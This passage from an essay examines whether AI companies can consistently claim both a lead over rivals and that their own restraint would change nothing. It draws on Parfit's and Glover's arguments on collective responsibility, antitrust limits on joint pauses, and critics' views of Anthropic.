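Each of the three companies can truthfully say that nothing would change if it alone stopped. But if the other two have already stopped, the third can delay the target by a year by stopping too. A company that doesn't know what the others will do should therefore consider the chance that they will both stop. If that chance is 5%, stopping would delay the target by an average of 0.6 months, or about 18 days. Parfit makes the same point about voting, where one vote is very unlikely to decide an election but the benefit is huge if it does.

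The zeros in the table also depend on the companies being independent. If a tenth of the others' progress had come from the company that stops, they would need 24/0.9, or about 26.7, months. Its stopping would then delay them by about 2.7 months, even though it had no lead.

The main objection to relying on joint restraint is that it might never happen. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every company and state would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that nobody could enforce one against a sufficiently powerful government. If so, a company commits itself to very little by promising to stop when everyone else does.

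Antitrust law may also prevent a joint pause. Felstead explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. The terms that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, would also help prove an illegal agreement. Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself to pause under public pressure. So a company that cites antitrust law as the obstacle to a joint slowdown still has to explain why it doesn't slow down on its own.

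One defence of joint restraint is that the companies' incentives may be less fixed than the objection implies. Parfit argues that true prisoner's dilemmas between two players are rare, because they require each player to make a final choice before learning the other's. When a few corporations deal with each other repeatedly, one company's choice may affect what the others do later, so refusing to cooperate is no longer clearly best even for the company that refuses. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly distinguishes whether people are racing from whether racing is in their interest. A city that suspects wooden horses are full of enemy soldiers has no reason to want the biggest one, even if other cities are hauling horses through their gates.

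### Does "others would do it" remove responsibility?

A company might still be responsible for what it builds even if stopping would change nothing. Philosophers have discussed the excuse that stopping would make no difference for decades, often with weapons as the example. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen (2022) uses the term "inconsequence argument" for the claim that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because its victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale.

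In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover judges an act by the difference it makes to the total outcome. If taking the job really made no difference, Glover would not call it wrong.

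But Glover thinks people who use this excuse usually overlook some of the consequences. A scientist who refuses the job could do more useful work elsewhere, which their replacement might never have done. Refusing on moral grounds may also change what colleagues think of the research, whereas the other applicants, if turned down, would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A scientist who takes the job can still campaign against chemical weapons, but many people will think the scientist is a hypocrite and stop listening.

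Glover accepts that an obscure scientist's refusal might have almost no influence, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. This is a problem for an AI company that makes both claims, because the more prominent it is, the more its refusal would influence everyone else. Claiming to lead the field makes the excuse of being replaceable less convincing, even if rivals could match the company's models tomorrow.

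Glover's argument can also help the company. He criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, which allows evil to enter the world as long as it doesn't come "through me". A person who follows it may avoid doing wrong themselves but leave other people worse off. If a more reckless developer really would take over and produce worse results, stopping to avoid blame would be self-indulgent.

Parfit adds that we should consider what people do together as well as what each does alone. In one of his cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither person makes any difference, given what the other does. Yet both clearly act wrongly, so Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

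Since this could make almost anyone responsible for almost anything, Parfit says the group that causes a harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. X and Y could have prevented the death together without Fred Astaire, so he isn't part of the group.

If three equally advanced AI developers release a dangerous system a year too early, preventing this would have required all three to hold back, so they share the responsibility. If one of them is three months ahead, it could have prevented the first three months of the early arrival by itself, so it alone is responsible for those months.

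*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) considers the view that someone is responsible only for what they could have prevented. By that standard, if two factories each dump enough pollutants into a river to kill the fish, neither is responsible for the deaths. The paper calls this a responsibility gap, and notes that the case is different if the factories act in turn and the second knows what the first did. AI companies are more like factories that act in turn, because they watch what the others do before deciding.

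Parfit thinks someone ought to contribute to a joint benefit if they believe that enough others will contribute too, but he doesn't think people must always make sacrifices that achieve nothing. A company that is sure its rivals will carry on could use this to argue that it has no duty to stop alone. But under his principle about joint harm, each person acts wrongly by joining in if they know that enough others will too and that the harm is greatest if everyone does. So whether the company is excused depends partly on whether building AI too fast is like joining in a harm or like failing to contribute to a benefit.

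In another of Parfit's cases, X has already given someone a fatal poison. Y can save a different person's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned person, painlessly and a few minutes before the poison would. Parfit thinks Y ought to do it. An AI company might see itself as Y because rivals have already created the danger and it can do some good that nobody else would. But Y did nothing to encourage X, whereas a leading AI company may have made its rivals go faster.

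Many developers would also reject the comparison with shooting or chemical weapons, because they don't accept that the world would be better if nobody built AI. Amodei thinks stopping would be undesirable even if it were possible. But he also thinks the industry is moving too fast, so he still needs an excuse for Anthropic's contribution to that speed.

Parfit also argues that someone who makes the best choice they can on their own may still fail to do what they ought to do. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and, if they can, persuade it to do so. Amodei's public campaign for a joint slowdown is this kind of persuasion, though a company that leads the field might persuade more people by slowing down first.

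### The pair that cannot be reconciled

If a company has a lead that rivals can never close, it cannot also be right that its restraint would delay nothing. If it held back, no one else would ever build the capabilities it would have built.

"Never close" could have a weaker meaning: rivals keep improving but stay the same distance behind for as long as the leader keeps going. If the leader stopped, that would delay the frontier by the length of the lead, unless the runner-up sped up by taking over the leader's staff and chips. In that case, the lead depended on people and machines that a rival could acquire, so the rival could have closed it after all.

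None of the executives' statements described earlier contains such strong versions of both claims. A company could come close by telling investors that its advantage will compound as AI takes over research, while telling legislators that others would soon do the same work. It could avoid the contradiction by saying that it is replaceable today but won't be in two years. It would then have to accept that its own restraint will matter more and more, just when its models are most dangerous.

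### Do the critics show an inconsistency?

Some critics say that Anthropic's actions contradict its warnings. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) proposed what he called an easy way to slow down AI that improves itself. The company with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would get access to it. He wrote that the frontier then wouldn't advance, by definition. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite.

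Under the proposal, rivals could use the leader's model to build a better one, so the frontier could still move. The proposal would slow progress only if the leader advances faster with its best model than its rivals would with the same model. It would also shrink the leader's advantage, which is part of what Howard wants. He doesn't favour a slowdown and would rather open the technology to as many people as possible.

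His point about consistency is better than the proposal. A company that wants AI to slow down and has the best model can decide how its own staff use that model without a treaty or a new law. Anthropic could keep the model from its frontier researchers without giving rivals more access, and its 14-day wait is a small step in that direction. It can reasonably say that it would lose the lead if it waited much longer, but the decision is still its own.

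Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He also thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way. These criticisms don't show that the two claims conflict, because an argument can be correct even if it benefits the person making it. But they are a good reason to check the parts of the argument that only Anthropic can vouch for, such as the size of its lead and the quality of its safety work.

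*Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that Anthropic's language in June was deliberately vague, and that this shows companies will not lead a slowdown. A reader who replied on the forum LessWrong thought uncertainty and competition fully explained the lack of firm commitments. The reader also saw no contradiction in being excited about AI's benefits, wanting to reduce its dangers, and telling different audiences about each.

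These attitudes are compatible, but a company that is uncertain can still say what would make it stop, for how long, and how much of its lead it would give up. Without those details, nobody can tell whether it has a reason for carrying on or would carry on regardless.

### Questions for anyone who makes both claims

- **How long is the lead?** The answer should be in months and should include models that the public cannot use. Without even a rough figure, nobody can tell whether stopping would buy a few days or half a year.
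- **What kind of restraint would change little?** Delaying one training run may have almost no effect, while stopping all frontier research for the same period could delay the frontier by several weeks. If the company dissolved, its rivals might get its staff and chips.
- **What would arrive late, and by how much?** Suppose the leader is three months ahead and the runner-up moves at 90% of its pace. If the leader stops, a target six months away arrives four months late, and one four years away arrives almost nine months late.
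- **Who are the "others"?** The company should name the developer that would take its place and give evidence that this developer is less careful. It should also say whether it assumes that every rival would carry on regardless, or has asked any of them to stop too.
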